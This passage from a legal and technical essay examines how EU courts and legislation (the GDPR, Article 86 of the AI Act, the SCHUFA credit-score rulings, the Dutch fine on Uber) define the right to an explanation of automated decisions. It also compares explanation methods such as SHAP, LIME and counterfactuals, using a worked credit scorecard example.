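A defender of the judgment could deny that the CJEU reinterpreted anything. On this view, European law has aimed since 1995 to stop institutions from judging people by calculations those people cannot question, and national courts and credit agencies had given people less than the law required. Good evidence supports this view. Bygrave had inferred as early as 2000 that an organisation must understand its own system well enough to explain it. The CJEU relied on the 2018 guidelines for its main limits, including the point that a company need not disclose the full algorithm. Richard de la Tour agreed in essence with an earlier Advocate General,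 Priit Pikamäe, who had concluded in 2023 that the duty covers the calculation method and "the reasons for a certain result". The CJEU's interpretations also normally apply from the day a provision took effect. The judges set no later date here, so a company that gave people less in 2019 than the judgment requires was already in breach of the law.

This view is convincing for the years since 2018 but less so for earlier years. The court's main argument was that people need an explanation to contest a decision, and it drew support from Recital 71. The 1995 Directive had no such recital, and it mentioned a chance to put one's point of view only as an example of a safeguard. A court could have reached the same result under the Directive, but it would have needed a different argument. Either way, what a refused customer could obtain in practice changed in 2025.

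### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024. It covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

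Article 86 drops the word "logic" and the requirement that the decision be solely automated. It covers the decision and what the machine contributed to it, whereas the GDPR's phrase concerns what happens inside the machine. A loan officer who refuses an applicant after looking at an AI-generated score would have to explain the score's influence and the main grounds for the refusal. The new wording does not depend on the system having readable rules. But a deployer might satisfy it with a thin answer, for instance that the score was one of three factors and was too low, without explaining how the system arrived at the score.

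BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. This argument applies the CJEU's functional reading of the GDPR to Article 86, and a court could easily adopt it, since both provisions contain the word "meaningful".

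The article is also narrower because it applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and excludes one of them, critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it will therefore probably have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The article may also leave a gap in cases like CK's, where the credit agency ran the system but the phone operator took the decision, because it is unclear whether a company that merely buys a score is a deployer.

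Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Chapter III rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the main requirements for them, start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover.

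People may not yet be able to use the right in Article 86, because it depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". The list exists, but the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system meets the description until then. An applicant could answer that the legislature postponed three sections of Chapter III and could have postponed Article 86 as well, but did not.

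The Act's transitional rule helps deployers. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the rule exempts a bank from Article 86 even after December 2027 if the bank keeps its present scoring system unchanged. For now, a customer refused by a fully automated system has a stronger case under the GDPR and the 2025 judgment than under Article 86.

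## Who is owed the explanation: automation, secrecy and proof

The CJEU's 2025 judgment settled how much a company has to explain to people whom the duty covers. Under the GDPR, these are normally people affected by a decision described in Article 22. There must be a decision about them, made "based solely on automated processing", with legal or similarly significant effects. Terms like these are scope conditions, meaning that they decide whether a duty applies at all. Courts have reinterpreted them too, mostly in disputes about SCHUFA, and a refused customer's chances of getting an explanation now depend largely on what she can prove about the bank without seeing its files.

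### When a score counts as a decision

Credit scoring often involves three parties. A credit bureau calculates a customer's score and sends it to a bank, which refuses the customer credit. If only the bank's refusal counts as a decision, the customer has nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank does not know the formula and the bureau that knows it did not make the decision.

The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in Case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding*. A lender had turned down a borrower after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. SCHUFA told the borrower the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual items and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that SCHUFA makes a decision by calculating the score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

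According to slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024), the court reasoned that when several companies are involved, a narrower reading would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection, and would prevent people from using their right to information about the logic involved. A poor SCHUFA score also leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in nearly all cases, according to the slides.

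The judgment changed the test for "solely" from whether anyone at the bank had considered the application to whether anyone intervened in the bureau's calculation, which nobody does. What the bank's staff did still matters, but only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score.

That test is vague. The German version of the judgment uses the word *maßgeblich*, and Börsen-Zeitung's sarcastic comment *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial* points out that the dictionary defines it as both "decisive" and "to a considerable extent". These are different tests, because a score that makes up a third of a bank's assessment has considerable influence, but in many applications it will not be decisive.

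The 2023 judgment is a reinterpretation under the test for drift. In 2014 the German Federal Court of Justice had treated a SCHUFA score as mere preparation for a human decision, under a provision worded much like Article 22. New technology does not explain the difference, because under the 2023 judgment a bureau makes decisions even if its computer only adds up the points on an old-fashioned scorecard, provided banks rely on the result.

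The new reading also called into question whether SCHUFA's automated scoring was legal. Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers unless an exception applies, so cep, a think tank, describes the automated calculation of a score as a "decision" that is in principle prohibited. A court that grants a customer an explanation on this basis also implies that the bureau needed a legal basis for scoring her automatically. This may be one reason why many German courts were slow to grant requests for explanations.

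### Bayreuth: one score for each item left out

One court, LG Bayreuth, did grant a request in April 2025. The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. All of them refused her, some without explanation and others citing her poor SCHUFA score.

SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions and only passed on scores. It said its contracts prohibited customers from processing the scores further by automated means. On that argument, the claimant would have to prove, for each refusal, that the bank had relied on the score. The court instead presumed that companies that pay for SCHUFA's scores are strongly influenced by them. It also thought that a bank re-examining an application after a bad score would be highly unusual in a mass business such as small consumer loans. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption but offered no evidence about how its customers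 decide.

The claimant still had to show that a bank had refused her after receiving a score. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, and she removed some entries. SCHUFA had said only that it did not know what had happened. The court doubted that this was an adequate answer from a company that had contracts with all the banks concerned.

For every remaining entry, SCHUFA had to disclose the score, the data behind it and the weight of each item. The court required SCHUFA to show each item's weight by stating what the score would have been without that item.

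Suppose a bureau had calculated the 480 points of the applicant in the scorecard example. It would have to tell her that her score would be 535 without the short credit history and 545 without the missed payment. From these numbers she can work out both deductions:

535 − 480 = 55 and 545 − 480 = 65.

On a scorecard, then, the Bayreuth method discloses the weights completely, at least for the items in her file.

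The method needs a correction when items overlap. If she has missed two payments and the system deducts the same 65 points however many she misses, removing either one leaves her score unchanged. A bureau could then truthfully report that neither payment had affected her score. The court anticipated this and ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually, and to state the score without the whole group. Grouping similar items is not enough for models in which very different items interact, because nobody knows in advance which items to group.

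The explanation would also leave out the pass mark of 560, because the bank sets it and the bureau may not know it, so the applicant would not learn that 545 points are still too few. The 2023 judgment made the bureau answerable for its score, but the applicant may still need information from the bank to understand why she failed.

The court did not think competitors could use such answers to rebuild SCHUFA's system. It added that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that supply it with data. One customer's answer reveals little, but thousands of customers who pooled theirs could reconstruct a good part of a simple scorecard. In any case, the court rejected SCHUFA's general reference to trade secrets, partly because the company had announced that it would give comparable information in future.

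The claimant also received €3,000 in damages. The court accepted that the banks might have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. It compensated her for the feeling of powerlessness that comes from not knowing which data count for or against you, or how to behave.

### Why SCHUFA won its appeals

In October 2025, by contrast, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced a score and to explain the score's significance, but not to reveal the algorithm. It also considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimants. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside four such judgments (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) and sent the cases back to Dresden.

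Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the lead case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had supplied about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the probability that he would meet his obligations and ratings for types of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probabilities SCHUFA had given to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

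The Federal Court agreed with the claimants on much of the law. It held that SCHUFA makes a decision when it calculates a score, even before it sends the score to a bank, and that this decision is solely automated. The remaining condition is that the score significantly affects the person, which happens only if a third party actually relies on it to decide about a contract. The Dresden judgment failed because the court there had not examined this for each score, which it must now do.

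This condition may exclude the "base score" from the right to an explanation. Every claimant's letter included one, expressed as a percentage of a theoretical maximum of 100, and the man in the lead case had 20.22%. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only for the person's own information and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, no bank can rely on it, and the Federal Court sees no right to an explanation of how SCHUFA calculated it, even though it is the one score SCHUFA produces especially for that person.

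Dresden may have to look more closely at how the scores relate to each other. LG Bayreuth described SCHUFA as adjusting the base score up or down for each industry and type of transaction. If that is correct, the bank receives the base score in adjusted form, and a customer could argue that she cannot understand the adjusted score without knowing the base score. This argument fails if SCHUFA calculates the two scores separately from the same data.

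The Federal Court also found the Dresden order too vague where it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to the score's "significance". The claimants may now reword their requests. A statute can leave such phrases open because a court will apply them later, but a court order must be clear enough to enforce because there is no later stage at which to settle its meaning. CK had this problem when she tried to enforce her judgment in Vienna. The Bayreuth order avoids it because anyone can check whether SCHUFA has supplied a number for each item.

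### A refusal soon after a score

Before the Federal Court's ruling, several higher regional courts had left customers largely without help in proving that a bank relied on a score. In June 2025, the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) placed the burden of proof on the customer and did not require the bureau to help, reasoning that a bureau knows as little as the customer about how banks reach their decisions. Its test for a significant effect included whether the customer was unable to get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms.

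The Federal Court drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It reasoned that three parties are involved, none of them has all the information, and the right is useless if the customer always bears the consequences. Under the principle of effectiveness, national courts must make EU rights enforceable in practice. The customer therefore needs to show only that the bureau sent a company a score and that this company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the company relied strongly on the score.

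The ruling expressly rejects the stricter approach of six higher regional courts, in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. It also rejects the argument based on banks' duty under German banking law to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not establish how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

Hubrig's guest commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". If lightning strikes (SCHUFA sends a score) and thunder follows (the bank refuses), the score is presumed to be the cause. Hubrig writes that this reverses the burden of proof, which slightly overstates the effect. According to Pfitzer, the customer still bears the burden in principle, and SCHUFA only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption. A letter from the bank stating that the customer's income was too low might be enough, and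 the customer would then have to prove her case in the ordinary way.

This is still the most useful part of the ruling for customers, and it does not change the wording of the GDPR or any definition of "decision". In June 2025, a customer in Nuremberg with two dated letters, one showing a score and one a refusal, had little chance of getting an explanation. Sixteen months later, the same two letters establish a presumption in her favour. Anyone who compared only what courts said about "logic involved" would miss this change.

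### The end of general secrecy

SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that all four judgments reject this as a general claim, although SCHUFA won all four appeals. Following the CJEU, the Federal Court required a case-by-case balancing of interests even for a genuine trade secret.

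Once the duty applies, the 2023 letters are not enough. They rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "––", and the Federal Court wants SCHUFA to explain the criteria behind these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. SCHUFA also has to address obvious inconsistencies, such as a single bank receiving both 2.13% and 22.43%. The CJEU's limits on formulas and step-by-step descriptions still apply.

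In 2014 a different panel of the same court had held that the weights were a trade secret. Lecture slides by Blasek (2025) report that people were still given only a broad account of the method, such as "logistic regression", and were not told which items had gone into the score or how much weight each carried. Logistic regression is a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, but the name alone is no use to a layperson. The 2026 ruling therefore reverses what German customers could expect on weights, though the GDPR's new wording and the CJEU also contributed to the change.

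The ruling requires less detail than the Bayreuth court did. An explanation of how SCHUFA weighs "payment problems" against "length of credit history" need not include the 65 points our applicant lost for the missed payment. Whether she gets that number may depend on how the claimants reword their requests and how the Dresden court rules on them.

The Federal Court held that people have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of a score's "significance", which includes how scientifically sound the scoring model is. LG Bayreuth had reached the same result, remarking that a probability is a probability. But a borrower with a score of 20.22% might reasonably want to know how often people with that score actually pay. She can dispute the entries in her file and now perhaps the weights, but she gets no information she could use to challenge the model as a whole.

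### Criticism from both directions

Three weeks before the ruling, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused the German civil courts of "business as usual". The "principle of ineffectiveness" in her title plays on the requirement to make EU rights effective. The CJEU had limited credit bureaus and strengthened people's rights in three judgments in 2023 and 2025, but in her view most German courts responded by finding new arguments for their old positions. They could instead have looked to France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers at all.

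The decisions of the six courts that the Federal Court overruled are good evidence for her complaint. The ruling addresses part of the complaint, since the presumption rests on the principle she said the courts were neglecting.

Hubrig objects to the remaining condition, under which people cannot find out how SCHUFA weighs their data until they have missed out on a loan or a flat. She argues that this reduces the right of access from a way to control one's data to a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year would like to know now which entry to deal with first.

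The wording of the GDPR gives her some support. Article 15 requires information about the logic involved "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which leaves room for a wider duty. According to slides by Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of national authorities that replaced the Article 29 Working Party, favours providing this information for all profiling, though this is disputed. Courts have tended to read the phrase as limiting the duty to Article 22 decisions. In an Austrian case about a mail-order company that could automatically refuse payment by instalments, the lower court also treated Article 22 as a precondition of the duty (gesetzefinden.at, 2026).

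The best argument for the Federal Court's position comes from the CJEU's 2025 judgment, which held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest an automated decision. Someone no bank has refused has nothing to contest yet. But the right of access also exists so that people can check whether a company processes their data lawfully, and they have that interest even before a refusal. The CJEU has not been asked to decide between these purposes for a score that no one has used.

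Hubrig reports that SCHUFA presented the outcome as a success in a press release. It was a success on the narrow legal point, because SCHUFA does not have to explain its weights to everyone who wants an explanation. Many observers also thought the cases hardly mattered any more, since they concerned letters from 2023 and SCHUFA was already replacing the scores involved.

### A new score and a new German rule

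SCHUFA introduced a replacement for its old credit scores on 17 March 2026. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls it one of the most significant recent changes to consumer credit scoring in Germany, where SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. SCHUFA advertises the new score as more transparent. It uses only twelve criteria, so it should be much easier to explain than the old ones.

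In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), published an analysis of cases that people brought to its members' advice centres between March and May. Some reported that their scores had dropped markedly when the system changed, although their finances and payment behaviour had stayed the same. They could not tell why, and when they asked, they did not always get concrete information about the factors or their weights.

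People usually go to an advice centre because something has gone wrong, so the analysis cannot show how common these problems are. A drop in someone's score does not prove an error either, because a new model will place some people higher and others lower on the same facts. A Bundestag paper on the new score concludes more generally from such reports that a credit rating depends largely on a statistical model's assumptions and weights, not only on the person's behaviour. In the scorecard example, this would be like learning that a missed payment now lowers the score by 90 points rather than 65. The applicant can read the new number but still cannot see the records that would justify it.

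Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. The older provision, section 31, set conditions for the use of credit scores. The German court that referred the 2023 case to the CJEU seriously doubted its validity, and the CJEU left it to that court to decide whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR. LG Bayreuth found that section 31 could not authorise SCHUFA's scoring. An expert statement submitted to the Bundestag explains that the GDPR contains no clause letting member states regulate scoring as such, so the government relied on Article 22(2)(b), which lets them authorise solely automated decisions if they protect the people concerned.

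The government's 2024 bill used that exception, but it lapsed before the Bundestag voted on it. It would have required bureaus to tell people, on request, which criteria influenced a score most strongly, how the bureau weighted them and how significant the score was. The Bayreuth claimant asked for these things in nearly the same words, which the Federal Court later found too vague for a court order. The court also found that the GDPR did not cover "significance" at all. Pfitzer notes that the new rule becomes relevant here.

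According to the Federal Court, the right of access does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. A bureau that scores people with the national legislature's permission should therefore have to explain its scores on the same terms as one without it.

### Human involvement and the fine on Uber

In disputes over credit scores, courts had to decide whose decision counts. When one company runs the system and acts on the result, the dispute is about whether a person took part in the decision. The regulators' 2018 guidelines warned companies not to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

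The largest penalty so far for unlawful automated decision-making is the Dutch data protection authority's €824,990,000 fine on Uber, summarised in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's system had blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement. The blocks were temporary when the system flagged suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanent when reviews stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber, so the decisions significantly affected them.

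The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. It relied on Article 13, which requires companies to inform people without being asked. A driver who does not know that a program blocks accounts below a certain rating has no reason to ask how the program works or to demand that a person review the case.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. The French authority passed it to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

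A rule that blocks drivers below a certain average rating does not require advanced AI. It would be easy to explain in one sentence, and Uber's obligation to explain it did not depend on any new reading of "logic". More capable systems raise a different problem. Suppose a language-model agent reads loan applications and drafts a decision with reasons, and an employee approves or changes each draft. If the agent is often wrong, the employee has to read the files and will sometimes overrule it. As the agent improves, she finds fewer mistakes, reads less and approves more. At some point her approval is no longer meaningful involvement and the decisions become solely automated, even though neither the company's procedure nor the law has changed.

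That would be a shift of application, and the duty would cover more people. It would also be very hard to prove. The company can show that an employee approved every refusal, while the applicant would need to know how long the employee took and how often the employee disagreed. The German presumption does not directly help the applicant, because it concerns a bank's reliance on another company's score. A court could extend the reasoning, since here too one side has all the information, and require the company to produce those figures. Without a requirement like that, a company could keep an employee in the process who changes nothing, and the duty would fail to protect the people it was meant for.

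### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would rewrite the beginning of Article 22 of the GDPR. Instead of giving people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, the article would state when companies may make them. The permitted cases would stay the same: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

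The important change is to the meaning of "necessary". Today, a bank that relies on the contract exception is open to the objection that automation was not necessary because an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The proposal would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would not remove the duty to explain them, because Article 15 refers to the decisions described in Article 22 and the proposal keeps that description. The proposal could even entitle more people to an explanation. If banks no longer need an employee's approval for their procedures to be lawful, some will drop it, and their customers will no longer have to prove that the approval was a formality. The proposal changes nothing for customers of banks that keep the approval, or for anyone with a score that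 no bank has yet used.

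## What can be explained about an opaque model

The leading cases mostly concerned scores that the company could have written out, so they do not fit the theory that courts imposed the stronger duty to explain because AI models became harder to understand.

### Secrecy and complexity in the leading cases

SCHUFA's older scores came from logistic regression. The formula was long, and Blasek counts more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's six industry scores. But customers couldn't see it because SCHUFA kept it secret, not because it was too complex. The expert's list in CK's case also suggested something very like a scorecard.

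German law had also encouraged simple methods. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act accepted only scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical procedures, and Blasek gives logistic regression as an example. She also quotes SCHUFA's chief executive, who said the company does not use complex AI models because they would make its scores harder to explain. If that is true, the expectation of an explanation limited the technology SCHUFA used.

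The CJEU ruled more directly on technical opacity in *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19), a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data that Górski (2026) cites in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. EU law let security authorities screen passengers against "pre-determined criteria", and the court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. It reasoned that with opaque AI it might be impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), the judgment requires authorities to be able to explain both the system as a whole and the individual result.

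The judges were considering what systems authorities might use, not a particular model that nobody could explain. They rejected systems that learn by themselves for passenger screening, whereas the ruling in CK's case allows a credit agency to use a complex system as long as it explains the result.

So the courts strengthened the duty to explain in disputes over fairly simple models. The regulators in 2018 and the CJEU in 2025 both said that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain, but these disputes did not test whether a company with a truly opaque model can give the explanation the CJEU requires. That depends on what the available explanation methods can do.

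### Feature attribution

A lender that cannot write its model as a readable formula can still run it on any number of invented applicants and compare the scores. Feature attribution uses such runs to divide an applicant's score among the inputs, assigning a number to each fact about her. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers developed more attribution methods as neural networks grew, to learn why a model had made a particular decision.

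One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, published in 2017. It rests on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains of a team among its members. Let *n* be the number of facts and *v(S)* the score when only the facts in the set *S* are present. The contribution of fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when fact *i* is added to the facts in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The contribution of fact *i* is therefore the average change in the score when it is added, taken over all orders in which the facts can be added one at a time. The contributions of all the facts always add up to the difference between the applicant's score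 and the starting score.

Suppose the lender in the scorecard example switches to a machine-learned model but keeps the pass mark at 560. In the lender's records, borrowers with only a short credit history or only a missed payment usually paid their debts, but those with both often did not. The new model therefore lowers an applicant's score only slightly for one of these problems but sharply for both together.

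| Applicant's record | Scorecard | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 600 | 600 |
| Only a short credit history | 545 | 590 |
| Only a missed payment | 535 | 580 |
| Both | 480 | 480 |

Our applicant has both problems, so she gets 480 points from either system. To explain the new model's score, start with the short history. It costs 10 points, and adding the missed payment then costs another 110. In the other order, the missed payment costs 20 points and the short history another 100. The averages are:

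short credit history: (−10 − 100) / 2 = −55

missed payment: (−110 − 20) / 2 = −65

These are the same as the scorecard's deductions, so a letter listing them would be identical under both systems. With the scorecard, she can add back the 65 points and correctly predict that clearing the missed payment would bring her to 545, and the lender would still refuse her. With the new model that prediction is wrong, because clearing the missed payment would bring her to 590 and the lender would accept her. If the missed payment was someone else's, she could conclude from the letter that it is not worth disputing.

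This is a loss of function under the test for drift. The lender sends the same page as before, with every number calculated correctly, but the applicant can no longer use it to work out what would change the result.

The lender could report the combination separately, with 10 points for the short history, 20 for the missed payment and a further 90 for having both. That adds only one line when there are two facts, but twelve facts form 66 pairs and 4,095 sets of one or more. Most of these may hardly matter in a given case, but the CJEU requires the explanation to be concise, so someone has to decide which to leave out.

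The method LG Bayreuth ordered, which removes one item at a time, works better here. It gives a score of 580 without the short history and 590 without the missed payment, so an applicant who knows the pass mark can see that either change would be enough to pass. But the court used this method to show each item's weight, and it doesn't do that for the new model. The two differences are 100 and 110 points, which sum to 210, although she lost only 120.

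### How faithful attributions are

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Some methods, such as LIME, include a measure of it. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's results for cases near the applicant's, and the remaining error shows how good the fit is. If all four cases in the table count equally, LIME also gives −55 and −65. The sum fits the scorecard perfectly but misses each of the new model's scores by 22.5 points. If the lender reported that error, an expert would know that the two numbers leave something out, but the applicant probably would not.

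Attributions also depend on the starting point, which in the example is a person with neither problem. If the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has a short credit history but no missed payment, the missed payment accounts for the whole 110-point difference and the credit history for none of it. Both answers are correct, but only the lender chooses the comparison. With 250 inputs, no computer could try every set of facts, so the software has to estimate the contributions unless the model has a simple structure it can use.

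*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model that made identical predictions. In every dataset, both SHAP and LIME produced systematically different attributions for tree-based models, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, than for models that use weighted sums. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same people and give them different reasons.

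This weakens the idea that an attribution reveals why the applicant was a bad risk, because the attribution describes only one model and the lender might just as well have used another. Both explanations may still be faithful, since two models can reach the same result in different ways. The choice of attribution method also matters. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods and found that none was best in all conditions. It warned that a lender that chooses a method by reputation may get explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

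### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a case as close as possible to the applicant's that the model would have decided the other way. It doesn't use weights. For our applicant, it distinguishes the two systems, which an attribution does not. The scorecard would accept her only if both problems disappeared, while the new model would accept her if either did. This is a good reason to prefer counterfactual explanations, the form the CJEU suggested in 2025.

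However, "as close as possible" depends on how one measures distance. Someone has to decide whether an extra year of credit history is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment, so some software offers several counterfactuals instead of one. The advice can also go out of date, because the lender may replace its model while an applicant spends two years building up a credit history.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises the more basic objection that counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. A refused applicant may accept the decision and want to know what to change before she applies again, which computer scientists call recourse. Or she may want to contest the decision because she believes she would have repaid the loan. The CJEU tied the explanation to contesting. Sandra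 Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who introduced counterfactuals to this debate, argued that these could also help people contest decisions, but according to Freiesleben and colleagues, the three did not say when such a challenge should succeed.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with 23 months of credit history and tells her it would have accepted her with 24. She might object that two people so alike should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right, the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case. But the mistake may be accepting the person with 24 months, in which case the lender should refuse both. She may also be wrong to object, since small differences sometimes matter. A lender has good reason, for example, to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

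Similar proofs exist for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. Even if an applicant is right about how lending should work, a conflict between that view and these explanations shows only that the model makes an error on some similar application, not necessarily the applicant's own.

The law may not require as much as these proofs do. Under the GDPR, an applicant can ask for a person to review the decision without first proving that it was wrong. Signs of a nearby error may give the reviewer a reason to look more closely. The proofs also measure errors only against the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. They leave out the objection that a lender should not count someone's age or district against them, even if these predict repayment.

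Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving applicants other kinds of evidence. Applicants should see the data the lender used and be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. Our applicant could then enter her record without the missed payment and see the result, instead of relying on the lender to choose the comparison. She should also be able to submit facts the model never considered, such as a new employment contract.

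Their most unusual proposal concerns chance. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a lender could have ended up with any of many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would accept the applicant while 70 would refuse her. At least 30 of them are wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if she should get the loan and 30 are wrong if she should not. The lender's own model may still be right, but her refusal depended partly on luck, which no attribution or counterfactual for a single model would reveal.

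They argue that people may already have a right to such evidence under the GDPR. That would require reinterpreting the GDPR further, because the CJEU did not say that people may try out the model themselves.

### How lawyers judge these methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of this kind satisfy the GDPR. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on German credit data. In their scenario, a bank refused a customer's loan application if the model predicted too high a risk. The experts saw explanations from SHAP and from two methods that produce counterfactual cases or rules. In a questionnaire, they assessed these explanations from the position of the bank's own legal adviser. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

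The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied depended closely on whether it would help the customer exercise her rights. The CJEU adopted much the same test a month later.

The study had too few participants to show how lawyers in general would judge these methods. It also tested the methods under favorable conditions, because it assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them. A real lender chooses the method, the starting point and the counterfactual, and it may prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

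Legal analysis has reached similar conclusions. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially because they do not reliably give correct explanations or indicate how certain those explanations are. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

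Górski goes further and calls technical explanations for consumers a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply without telling people anything they can use. He would replace them with a justification: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. He compares this with a court judgment, in which a judge gives reasons that others can examine without having to report what happened in their brain.

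A justification would be easier to read and dispute than a table of attributions, but a lender could write a convincing one that has little to do with its model. CK had this kind of complaint, since the account she received did not match the decision. A company that justifies a refusal by the applicant's low income, when the model's output depended mainly on her address, has not explained the procedure "actually applied". Górski's proposal would therefore also need a check that the justification is faithful to the model. For an opaque model, the lender would have to run that check with the same technical methods that he considers unsuitable for customers. Those methods would make more sense as evidence for an auditor or court than as the explanation itself.

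Górski also relies on the newer, revised Consumer Credit Directive. Since 20 November 2026, it has given borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of their credit assessment, including the "logic" and risks of any automated processing. This right applies whenever such processing is involved, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. But the EU has again left "logic" undefined, and he notes that the word could mean anything from a general description of the system to its full mathematics.

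### Opacity as a design choice

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the importance of technical opacity is "often overstated". In their view, much opacity is deliberate, and companies that cite trade secrets or the risk that people will manipulate the system may be hiding poor decisions. Even if nobody can follow a model's calculations, the company can disclose the model's training data, main design choices and error rate. They apply this argument to language models and agents as well.

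Cofone and Strandburg put particular weight on patterns of error. A credit model can refuse people who would have repaid or accept people who would not, and it may make these errors more often for some groups than for others. A lender can report these error rates without revealing its formula. If the rates look suspicious, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the lender must disclose more unless it can justify them. They mention a program Amazon developed to screen job applications. Amazon discovered by testing the program that it disadvantaged women, which did not require a complete account of its calculations.

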